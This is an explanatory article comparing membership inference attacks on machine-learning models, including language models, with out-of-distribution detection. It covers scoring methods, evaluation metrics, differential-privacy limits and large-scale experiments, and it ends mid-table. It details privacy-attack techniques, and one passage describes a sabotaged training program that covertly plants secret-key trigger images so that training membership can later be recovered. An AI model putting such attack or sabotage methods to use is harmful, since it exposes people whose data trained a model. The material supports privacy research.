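# How knowing what a model was trained on differs from recognising out-of-distribution inputs

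## What do "trained on" and "out of distribution" mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong each output is with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Whether an input was one of these training examples is a separate question from whether it comes from the same kind of source as they did.

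Membership inference means trying to work out, from a model's behaviour or internals, whether an item was in its training data. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace the idea to genomics, where researchers showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a particular genome was in the database used to compute them. Privacy is still a main reason to care about membership inference, and copyright is another. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) wrote *LLM Dataset Inference* with the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in mind.

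Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to recognise inputs that come from a different source than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017. It gives the example of a self-driving car that should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training.

### A sample and its source

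A training set is a finite list of items. The training distribution is the source of those items, treated as a probability distribution that gives every possible item some chance of appearing, including countless items that never did. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) treat the training set D as a sample from an underlying distribution 𝔻. A second sample from 𝔻 would give a different D.

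MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. If a network trains on the 60,000, those images are members of its training set. The 10,000 test images are non-members, but they are still in-distribution because they are the same sort of digits from the same source. It is much harder to say what the source is for a language model trained on a large part of the web.

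Carlini and colleagues define the membership question with a game. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either an item from the training set or a fresh item from the same distribution. The opponent receives the item, may query the model, and must say which way the coin fell.

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) calls a text a member if it is in the model's training set and a non-member if it is not. Because documents quote and copy one another, this definition also needs a rule for what counts as the same text. Most definitions use overlap. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) cites a rule of 50 shared characters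 for GPT-4 and one of eight shared tokens for Llama 3. A text can be a non-member even if most of its pieces appear in the training data. In one collection of GitHub code, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that non-members shared on average 76.9% of their 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive units of text) with members.

### Different, very different, or merely odd

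An in-distribution input comes from the training distribution, whether or not it was in the training set, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. Researchers sort the differences into two types.

Semantic shift introduces new classes or kinds of content, as when a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of an aeroplane. Covariate shift changes appearance or style but leaves the correct label the same. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that must then label drawings of dogs. With x for the input and y for its label, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Under semantic shift, the training and test labels do not overlap.

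Most OOD research concerns semantic shift, and the survey by Yang and colleagues explains why. People usually want a classifier trained on photos of dogs to handle a drawing of a dog, but it has no right answer for an aeroplane if that isn't one of its classes. Medical imaging is an exception, since a cautious hospital may want the system to refuse any input that differs from its training data.

The choice of definition matters in borderline cases. If the training photographs show only some breeds of dog, Valdenegro-Toro counts the missing breeds as OOD. The label-based definition in *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for OOD detectors (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), does not, because a missing breed still belongs under the label "dog".

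Covariate shift also comes in degrees. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at successive levels of brightness, with no clear point at which the images stopped being in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly, only the training items are unambiguously in-distribution, and that researchers count the held-out test images as well by convention. The same experiment shows that "OOD" and "wrong" are different properties, since the network still classified four in five of the mildly brightened images correctly and misclassified some of the originals.

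Near OOD inputs resemble the training data, and far OOD inputs clearly do not. For CIFAR-10, the usual near example is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, and MNIST is a common far one. Sources disagree about where some datasets belong. OpenOOD lists Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, as near to MNIST, while Valdenegro-Toro's table lists it as far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as far from CIFAR-10. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measured the distances with CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors, and put SVHN in a middle group. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, *Exploiting Local Flatness* splits near from far by how hard detection is,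 so near inputs are harder to detect by definition.

An outlier need not be OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may simply lie in a thinly populated region of the training distribution. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST and looked at which test digits gave the most uncertain predictions. Some were malformed or unusually drawn, but they came from the same source as the other digits in the set.

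### What there is to know about training

"Knowing what a model was trained on" can mean knowing whether a particular item, such as a paragraph or photograph, was in its training data. This is membership as defined in the coin-flip game.

Knowing what a model was trained on can also mean knowing about a collection or a whole domain, such as a novelist's books, a newspaper's archive or court opinions in general. Maini and colleagues call the test for a collection "dataset inference" and use the Harry Potter series as their example. The question is easier in one respect, because many weak signals can add up. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) splits documents into paragraphs, scores each paragraph, and runs a statistical test on all the scores from a document or a collection. A positive result is evidence about the document or collection as a whole and does not identify which paragraphs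 the model trained on.

The phrase can also refer to facts about the training process. The best known is the cutoff date, when the training data ends. Developers often publish this date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a language model released in September 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, and gives June 2026 for both. The two can differ because a model may train on a few documents about recent months without answering questions about those months reliably.

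*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a published cutoff date may cover only pretraining, the main phase of training on text, and leave out material that developers add afterwards. The model's release date is a firmer upper bound on the date of its training data. Researchers can also estimate a cutoff by asking a model about dated events and finding where its accuracy drops. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,713 questions about the news. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the published cutoff was July 2024, the measured drop came in September 2023, and the model's answer when asked was September 2021.

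Even the measured cutoff date depends on which facts are tested. Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of Llama 3.3 at about October 2023. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the same model on economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and found that its accuracy was at chance after mid-2021. Both are probably right about the facts they tested, since a model can have trained on a period's news and retained very few share prices from that period.

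### Where to look for the answer

One can test a model from outside by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. A tester with black-box access can only query the model, while one with white-box access can also inspect its weights. "Gray-box" access falls in between, but definitions differ. Maini and colleagues use it to mean that the tester also sees the loss on each text, while Wu and Cao use it to mean that the tester also knows part of the training data.

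Researchers can also look inside the network. Each input produces a pattern of numbers in the network's layers, called activations, and a simple classifier called a linear probe can be trained to read information from them. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six successive batches of questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a made-up alias. A probe could then tell aliases in the first batch from aliases in the last with about 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, even for aliases that weren't used to train the probe. The activations therefore contained information about when the model was trained on each alias, but a probe can't show whether the model uses that information.

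One can also ask a language model for a self-report, which is text it generates about its own training or knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model further to name the batch an alias came from, and it was about 80% accurate on aliases not used in that further training. Without such training, self-reports can be very inaccurate. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the right value for dated financial facts, and it did so for 76% of those where simple guessing strategies fail. Yet across the full set, it chose the option "I know this value" only 38% of the time.

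### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

Nearly every test in either field gives each input a number, the score, and compares it with a cut-off, the threshold. For text, a common score is the log-likelihood: how probable the model finds the text, averaged over its tokens. For a text of N tokens it is

(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

and the unit is nats per token, "nat" because the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The average of the three logarithms is −2.3, the same as if every token had a probability of one in ten. Scores closer to zero mean more predictable text. With the sign reversed, this average is the loss that a language model's training pushes down, which is why members tend to score higher than comparable non-members.

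Here are ten invented texts, ranked by the score an imaginary model gives them.

| Text | Score (nats per token) | Member? |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | yes |
| B | −1.9 | yes |
| C | −2.1 | no |
| D | −2.3 | yes |
| E | −2.6 | yes |
| F | −2.8 | no |
| G | −3.0 | no |
| H | −3.4 | yes |
| I | −3.6 | no |
| J | −4.1 | no |

If the threshold is −2.5, the test flags texts A, B, C and D as members because they score above it. It correctly identifies three of the five members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 60%, and wrongly flags one of the five non-members, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 20%. The wrongly flagged text, C, might be a string of stock phrases, which are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. Text H, a member the test missed, might be hard to predict because it is full of unusual names.

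Lowering the threshold raises the TPR but also the FPR. The AUC (or AUROC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It also equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it can be calculated by counting pairs. For example, five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. If the member scores higher in 20 of them, the AUC is 20/25, or 0.80. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

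An average like this can hide whether an attack exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same overall accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. On their CIFAR-10 network, a simple test that flags images with low loss as members had 60% accuracy, but it identified no members when the FPR was held to 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed, low FPR, and more recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) treats that as the main result and AUC as a supplement.

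TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags one non-member in a hundred. Ten texts are too few to measure it, since one false flag among the five non-members gives an FPR of 20%. The nearest equivalent is to allow no false flags, which means the threshold must be above text C. The test then catches only A and B, a TPR of 40%.

OOD researchers tend to look at the opposite end of the curve. With the same ten scores, "yes" in the last column can instead mark texts from the training distribution, and "no" texts from some other source. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution texts, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to drop far enough to accept H, which scores −3.4. It then also accepts C, F and G, which are three of the five OOD texts,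 giving an FPR@95 of 60%. Lower is better. A "false positive" here is an OOD input accepted as familiar, because OpenOOD and many others count in-distribution as the positive class. Valdenegro-Toro's formula uses the opposite direction, with high scores for OOD inputs, so it is worth checking the direction before comparing numbers from two papers.

The AUC is still 0.80. It depends only on the scores and on which inputs have which label, so a test of membership and a test of source can give the same AUC.

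## Why does an answer to one question not answer the other?

Suppose we train a network on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and show it four images: an ordinary "7" from the training set, an ordinary "7" from the 10,000 test images, a badly drawn training digit that is hard to read, and a photograph of a shoe.

| | Typical of the source | Not typical of the source |
|---|---|---|
| **In the training set** | Ordinary training "7" | Bizarre training digit |
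| **Not in the training set** | Ordinary test "7" | Photograph of a shoe |

Whether an image was in the training set and whether it looks typical are separate properties, so knowing one does not settle the other. For example, an image that looks typical may or may not have been in the training set.

The right-hand column mixes an outlier (the bizarre digit) with an out-of-distribution input (the shoe). A training item can be out-of-distribution only if it came from another source.

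In *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, Du, Jia and Song (2019) replaced some of the MNIST training digits with pictures of the letters A to J. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders tend to reconstruct unusual images poorly, so a high reconstruction loss suggests that an image is unusual. They scored the results with AUPR, a metric related to AUC that suits rare positives. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would score about 9 on their test images.

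When letters made up 0.1% of the training set, or 60 images, the loss picked out those 60 letters almost perfectly (99.9), even though the network had trained on them. It did about as well on fresh letters, which the network had not trained on (99.8). When letters made up 10% of the training set, the score for fresh letters fell to 68. The network still had not trained on those letters, but it had trained on 6,000 others like them.

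Unusual items are often the easiest to identify as members of the training set. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and measured how much training on each image changed a network's loss on it. The difference was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with random, mostly wrong labels. However, *Why Train More?* (2023) found that only some OOD items are especially exposed to membership inference, and concluded that an OOD score cannot determine whether an item was in the training set.

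### The two hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the evidence would be too surprising were it true. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) takes as its null that the item is a fresh draw from the training distribution. With P_train for that distribution, the two questions become:

- **Membership.** Null: x is a fresh draw from P_train. Alternative: x is one of the items in the training set.
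- **OOD detection.** Null: x is a fresh draw from P_train. Alternative: x is a draw from some other distribution, P_other.

Both tests have the same null hypothesis, which is true of the fresh test "7". Only their alternative hypotheses differ, so evidence against the null in one test need not support the alternative in the other.

A tester can simulate the membership alternative. Carlini and colleagues do so in their Likelihood Ratio Attack, LiRA, by training many "shadow models" on random samples of data, half of them with x included and half without. If f is the model under test, the ideal quantity to compute is

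Λ = p(f | trained with x) / p(f | trained without x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole network, so LiRA instead uses the network's confidence p in the correct label, rescaled as ln(p/(1 − p)). It then fits a bell curve to the values from each group of shadow models.

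In this invented example, every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. Shadow models trained on the bizarre digit give it an average score of 4, and the others give it an average of 0. For the ordinary "7", the averages are 6.2 and 6.0, because a network can classify it well without having trained on it. Suppose the network under test gives the bizarre digit a score of 3. The likelihood ratio is e^(−0.5)/e^(−4.5), or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. If it gives the "7" a score of 6.5, the ratio is 1.08, which is almost no evidence. Yet the network is more confident about the "7" (99.85%) than about the bizarre digit (95%), so a test that used confidence alone would wrongly rank the "7" as the more likely member.

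No such ratio is available for OOD detection, because P_other could be shoes, letters, street scenes or anything else. A detector has to rely either on assumptions about what foreign inputs will look like or on distance from the training data alone, and both approaches are limited in what they can guarantee.

A membership test's false-positive rate is also not guaranteed for inputs from a different distribution. If the threshold is set so that 1% of fresh digits exceed it, the false-positive rate is 1% for fresh digits but may differ for shoes. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) examined this with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and non-members from CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes. A version of LiRA that uses less compute, because it trains no shadow models on the item being tested, did little better than guessing. A plain confidence threshold achieved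 a high AUC, but only because the networks were less confident about the CINIC-10 images. Its AUC was 0.58 against ordinary CIFAR-10 non-members. Discarding low-confidence inputs beforehand does not help, because it also discards members that are hard to classify, like the bizarre digit.

Networks can also be confident about inputs unlike their training data. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, found that confidence-based membership tests on CIFAR-10 networks wrongly flagged more than a third of the images from STL-10, a similar but separate set of photographs, as training data. They also proved that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough constant pushes the confidence towards 100%. A confidence-based test would therefore mistake the shoe for a training digit if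 its pixel values could be scaled up without limit.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between keeping a classifier's confidence suitably low on unfamiliar inputs and limiting what it reveals about its training data. Their evidence is mixed. On photographs of dogs, a training technique called label smoothing reduced overconfidence and raised the AUC of one membership test from 0.78 to 0.86. The Laplace approximation also reduced overconfidence, but the AUC stayed at 0.78.

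### A lookup table and a model of the source

A program that stores all 60,000 training images and compares each input with the list answers the membership question perfectly. But it is useless as an OOD detector, because it reports all 10,000 test digits as new. It gives the same output for a test digit as for a shoe, so its AUC for telling them apart is 0.5.

A neural network comes closest to memorising without generalising when its training data has no pattern to learn. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings of tokens. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits of information per parameter (weight), and they completely memorised datasets small enough to fit. Memorising some random strings does not help a model predict another one from the same source.

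The opposite case is a model that has captured P_train exactly and retained nothing else about its training set. Members and fresh items are both draws from P_train. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) uses Bayes' rule to show that in the coin-flip game the item alone gives no evidence of whether it is a member, so any advantage the opponent has must come from the model. If the model would have been the same whichever items had been drawn, the opponent can only guess at membership. The model might still flag the shoe, because a source of handwritten digits is extremely unlikely to produce a photograph of a shoe.

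Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. Morris and colleagues measure where by separating what a model has learned about the source from what it retains about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation. They count the bits needed to encode a text using a second model that stands in for the source, and how many further bits the trained model saves.

Suppose the stand-in needs 40 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 25. The trained model has then memorised 15 bits of the sentence. If the trained model needs 45 bits instead, it has memorised zero, because the encoder uses whichever model needs fewer bits. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the answer. A model that has learned arithmetic could produce the answer without retaining anything about that text.

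### What the generalisation gap tells us

The generalisation gap is a model's average loss on fresh items minus its average loss on its training items. Yeom and colleagues prove an exact relation between this gap and the success of a simple membership attack. Suppose the loss is never negative and never exceeds some bound B. The attacker looks up the loss on an item and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and "member" otherwise. So:

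- the true-positive rate is 1 − (average loss on members)/B
- the false-positive rate is 1 − (average loss on fresh items)/B

Yeom and colleagues define the attack's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Subtracting one line from the other gives

advantage = generalisation gap / B

For example, let the loss be 1 when a classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the maximum loss B is 1. A network that correctly classifies 100% of its training images and 92% of new ones has a gap of 0.08. The attack labels every correctly classified image a member, so it flags all the members and 92% of the non-members. Its advantage is 0.08, which makes it right 54% of the time when half the images are members. If a different loss has a maximum of 10 and averages 0.1 on members and 0.5 on non-members, the gap is 0.4 and the advantage is 0.4/10 = 0.04.

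The theorem describes only this attack and does not limit how well others can do. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had the same gap of eight percentage points, and their simple loss threshold was right 60% of the time. The gap also gives no information about shoes, because it compares training items only with new items from the same source.

If the gap is zero, this attack has no advantage, but another attack might, partly because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions. If every member had a loss of 0.3, while half the fresh items had 0.1 and the other half 0.5, both averages would be 0.3, but a test that flagged only losses of 0.3 would never be wrong.

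Yeom and colleagues also describe a case in which a saboteur has altered the training program. For each training image, the program uses secret keys to generate meaningless "special" images and a label for each. The model learns to return those labels for the special images and otherwise behaves almost as it would have without the change. Anyone with the keys can generate the special images for a candidate image and check whether the model returns the matching labels. With ten classes and three keys, an image that wasn't in the training set would match by chance about one time in a thousand. The gap hardly changes, because ordinary inputs almost never coincide with the special ones. They also tried a version of this on real image networks and recovered membership with very little loss of accuracy.

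Even without sabotage, the gap between training and test accuracy can be a poor guide to how easily an attack can identify training images. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Carlini and colleagues trained had identical gaps, yet LiRA identified 100 times as many training images for one as for another at the same low false-positive rate. Their CIFAR-10 networks were also easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their ImageNet networks, despite having a smaller gap. Losses may be a better guide than accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. That seems plausible, since loss still varies with confidence after training accuracy has reached 100%.

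### The limit from differential privacy

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any single item could make only a limited difference to the resulting model. Developers usually achieve this by capping each item's influence on the weights and adding random noise during training. Two numbers describe the strength of the guarantee: ε (epsilon), which is smaller for stronger privacy, and δ (delta), a small allowance for failure. Du and colleagues state the definition as follows. For any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes E,

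Pr[outcome from d is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[outcome from d′ is in E] + δ

To apply this to membership, let d contain a particular "7", let d′ lack it, and let E be all the models for which a given test would flag that "7" as a member. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, an FPR of 1% and δ = 0.00001, the limit on the share of members correctly flagged is 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%. Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a test that wrongly flags ten non-members can correctly flag only about 27 members on average. This limit applies to every test, including one that inspects the weights.

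The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5 and an FPR of 1%, the formula's upper limit on the TPR is 148%, which is no restriction. Yeom and colleagues derived a simpler limit of e^ε − 1 on the advantage when δ is zero. At ε = 1, this limit is already 1.72, which is also no restriction because the advantage cannot exceed 1.

A network can still recognise foreign inputs. It learns what digits look like from thousands of examples, and no single one has to leave a trace. Du and colleagues retrained their autoencoders with differential privacy. When 10% of the training images were letters, heavy noise raised the score for spotting new letters from 68 to 97, because it made the rarer letters harder to learn. When only 0.1% were letters, the same noise lowered the score slightly, from 99.8 to 97.8. With five times as much noise, the network did not learn the digits properly and detection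 got worse. So training can strongly limit membership inference and still produce good detection of foreign inputs, provided that the network learns its task.

### "I was trained on this" and "this is not in my training data"

Once there is a rule for what counts as the same item, exactly one of these two statements is true, but finding evidence for them is a separate problem.

Suppose a test catches 20% of members (items in the model's training data) at a false-positive rate of 1%, and that an item is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. A flag raises the probability that the item is a member from 50% to 95%. If the test doesn't flag the item, the probability falls only to 45%, because the test also misses four out of five members. A trace of training on an item is therefore evidence that the model was trained on it, but the absence of a trace is only weak evidence that it wasn't,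 because the model may have kept nothing specific to the item or lost it during later training.

This asymmetry depends on how closely a model fits its training data, and it can even reverse. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images so well that a very high loss was a reliable sign of a non-member. All of the 1% of images with the highest loss were non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss were members. The lookup table is the extreme case, where a missing entry proves that the item was not in the training data. In contrast, Morris and colleagues' measurements imply that most large language models train on too much text for the loss to reveal whether an average item was included.

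Even a clear trace may not prove that a model was trained on an item. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that a convincing claim needs a known false-positive rate, meaning how often the test would flag the item if the model had not trained on it. Measuring this rate would require retraining a large model without the item, which is too expensive, and outsiders don't know exactly what else was in the training set. Zhang and colleagues think sound proofs are possible in special cases, such as when the data's owner planted distinctive random text in it before training. The developer may also be able to contest a claim with the "Proof-of-Repudiation" described in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which lets a model's owner plausibly deny that an item was in the training data.

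The wording is also ambiguous, and people often take "not in my data" to mean "unlike my data". A newspaper article published this morning is not in the training data of any model released last week, but its vocabulary, style and subject may all be ordinary. Likewise, an OOD detector set to accept 95% of ordinary digits would correctly accept about 9,500 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. None of these images are in the training data, so acceptance does not show that an image was trained on.

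### When OOD does imply non-membership

If every training item came from P_train, and P_train could never have produced x, then x is not in the training set. This applies to the shoe when the network was trained only on handwritten digits. But an input that is not in the training set could still have come from P_train, as the fresh "7" could.

An input from a different source may still have been in the training set if the two sources overlap. CINIC-10 consists of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 210,000 from ImageNet. Its distribution differs from CIFAR-10's, but more than one in five of its images is a CIFAR-10 image and may well have been used to train a CIFAR-10 network. A training set can also contain stray items from another distribution. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the letters were OOD relative to the digits, but some of them were in the training set. Counting the letters as part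 of the training distribution would remove this exception, but only because they would no longer be OOD.

The implication also applies only to inputs that really are OOD, and a detector's flag is only evidence that an input is OOD. Suppose a pile contains 1,000 training digits, 1,000 test digits and 1,000 shoes, and a detector flags 5% of each group of digits and 90% of the shoes. It flags 1,000 images, of which 950 are non-members, so a flag raises the probability of non-membership from 67% to 95%. This increase is entirely due to the shoes, because half of the 100 flagged digits were in the training set, the same proportion as among all the digits in the pile.

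## How can training on a particular document be detected, and how well does it work?

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference to machine learning. Shokri and colleagues trained shadow models to imitate the target, the model under attack. They ran each shadow model on its own training data and on an equal number of other records, labelled the outputs "in" or "out", and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Similar models trained on similar data behave similarly, so the classifier also worked on the target. On hospital discharge records from Texas, where a patient's presence in the dataset is itself sensitive information, the attack was over 70% accurate.

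That classifier does not account for how hard each item is. When Carlini and colleagues re-tested it on CIFAR-10, its average accuracy was 59.6%, close to the 63.8% of their own attack, LiRA. But at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, it identified only 0.3% of members, while LiRA identified 8.4%. Tests on language models have the same problem, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them.

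### Scores that need only one model

Let ℓ_t be the log-probability that the model gives to token t, given the tokens before it, and let T be the number of tokens. Four common scores use nothing else from outside the model except, in one case, a file-compression program:

- **Loss:** (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) / T, the average log-likelihood.
- **zlib ratio:** (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_T) / (size of the compressed text in bytes).
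- **Min-K%:** the average of the lowest K% of the ℓ_t.
- **Min-K%++:** the average of the lowest K% of (ℓ_t − μ_t) / σ_t. Here μ_t is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that position, and σ_t is the standard deviation.

The loss score is the baseline, and the other three are meant to correct it for how hard the text is to predict. Repetitive text compresses well and is also easy to predict, so the zlib ratio divides the loss by the text's compressed size, which partly offsets the low loss of stock phrases.

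Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K% in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They hypothesised that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Min-K% therefore averages over only the least probable tokens. Min-K%++ also compares the actual token's probability with those of the alternatives. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another score of this kind, explains that training pushes the probability of the actual tokens towards a local peak, so they should stand out from the other candidates.

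### Comparing the target with other models

A more direct way to allow for difficulty is to measure it with a reference model, a comparable model that did not train on the text. The reference ratio is

(average log-likelihood under the target) − (average log-likelihood under the reference)

The target model's log-probability for the text minus the reference model's is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. It is positive when the target model assigns the text a higher probability than the reference model does.

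Here is an invented example with two texts of 100 tokens each. The target trained on the letter but not on the contract.

| | Contract (non-member) | Family letter (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −120 | −200 |
| Loss score | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| Compressed size | 200 bytes | 270 bytes |
| zlib ratio | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Min-K%, with K = 20 | −4.0 | −5.5 |
| Average log-likelihood under the reference | −1.20 | −2.03 |
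| Reference ratio | 0.00 | +0.03 |

The first three scores rank the contract as more likely than the letter to have been in the training data, because its phrases are easier to predict. Only the reference ratio ranks the letter higher.

A gap of 0.03 might still be chance, since two models trained on different data will disagree slightly about any text. LiRA allows for this by using many reference models, its shadow models, and fitting one bell curve to those that trained on the text and another to those that did not. The tester therefore has to know the text before training the first group. A cheaper "offline" version uses only models that did not train on the text, and asks how unusual the target's score s would be among them:

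Λ = 1 − Pr[Z > s], where Z follows the bell curve fitted to those models' scores

If the models that never trained on the letter give it an average score of −2.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the target's score of −2.00 is three standard deviations above the average, and Λ is 0.999. If the standard deviation is 0.03, the target's score is only one standard deviation above the average, and Λ is 0.84, which means about one in six such models would score the letter at least as highly.

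### Thousands of reference models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so most tests for whether a language model was trained on a document have used weak reference models or none. On fair test sets, these tests often did little better than guessing. The tests may have been too weak, or training may leave too little trace to detect.

To separate these explanations, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They attacked each target model using LiRA with 128 reference models. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

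The target models in the main experiment trained on each text once, with 20 tokens per parameter, a widely used rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. LiRA clearly beat guessing on most of them, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, it was 0.553. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every size and could not fully explain why they rose and fell with size. When they instead gave every model the same amount of data, larger models were easier to attack.

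Repeating the training data made a bigger difference. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through its data. When the same model made two passes through half the data, which kept the total amount of text the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Ten passes raised the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 to 0.797.

These averages include many training texts that LiRA had only a near 50% probability of correctly calling members. That probability also varied widely between models that trained on the batches in a different order. LiRA could call a document a member in one run and a non-member in the next, although it was in the training data both times.

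So weak tests caused part of the earlier failure, but strong tests also have limited success after ordinary training. An outsider could not realistically use this method, because it would require training 128 models similar to the target. It is more useful for estimating how well tests that need less compute could do on models like these.

### Inserting documents by coin flip

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues directly measured how much one document changes a language model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 publishes the model's training data, code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

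AI2 first trained OLMo 2 1B on 4 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion tokens in a stage called mid-training. During mid-training, the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, falls steadily to zero. A number called a random seed fixes the order of the data, so Banaei and colleagues could repeat the whole stage with the same data in the same order, except at about 0.2% of the positions, where they substituted documents of their own. They used AI2's original run as the control.

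The researchers collected arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages, StackExchange posts and a few other texts, and sorted them into 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training. They flipped a coin to decide which one went into the training data, and left the other out. They also searched all the earlier training data and removed any supposedly new document that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.

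For each document d, they calculated its gain:

gain(d) = (average log-likelihood in the new run) − (average log-likelihood in AI2's run)

The effect of training on a document is then the inserted document's gain minus its partner's gain, averaged over the pairs. The partner's gain shows how much a document of that kind would have gained without being inserted.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The average effect was +0.0221 nats per token, which means one exposure made a typical token about 2% more probable (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, too often for chance to be a plausible explanation.

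### Why a clear effect identifies so few documents

The next table shows how well the scores separated the inserted documents from their partners. Guessing would give 0.5 and 1%.

| Score | Reference model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | none | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| zlib ratio | none | 0.517 | 1.2% |
| Min-K% | none | 0.527 | 1.3% |
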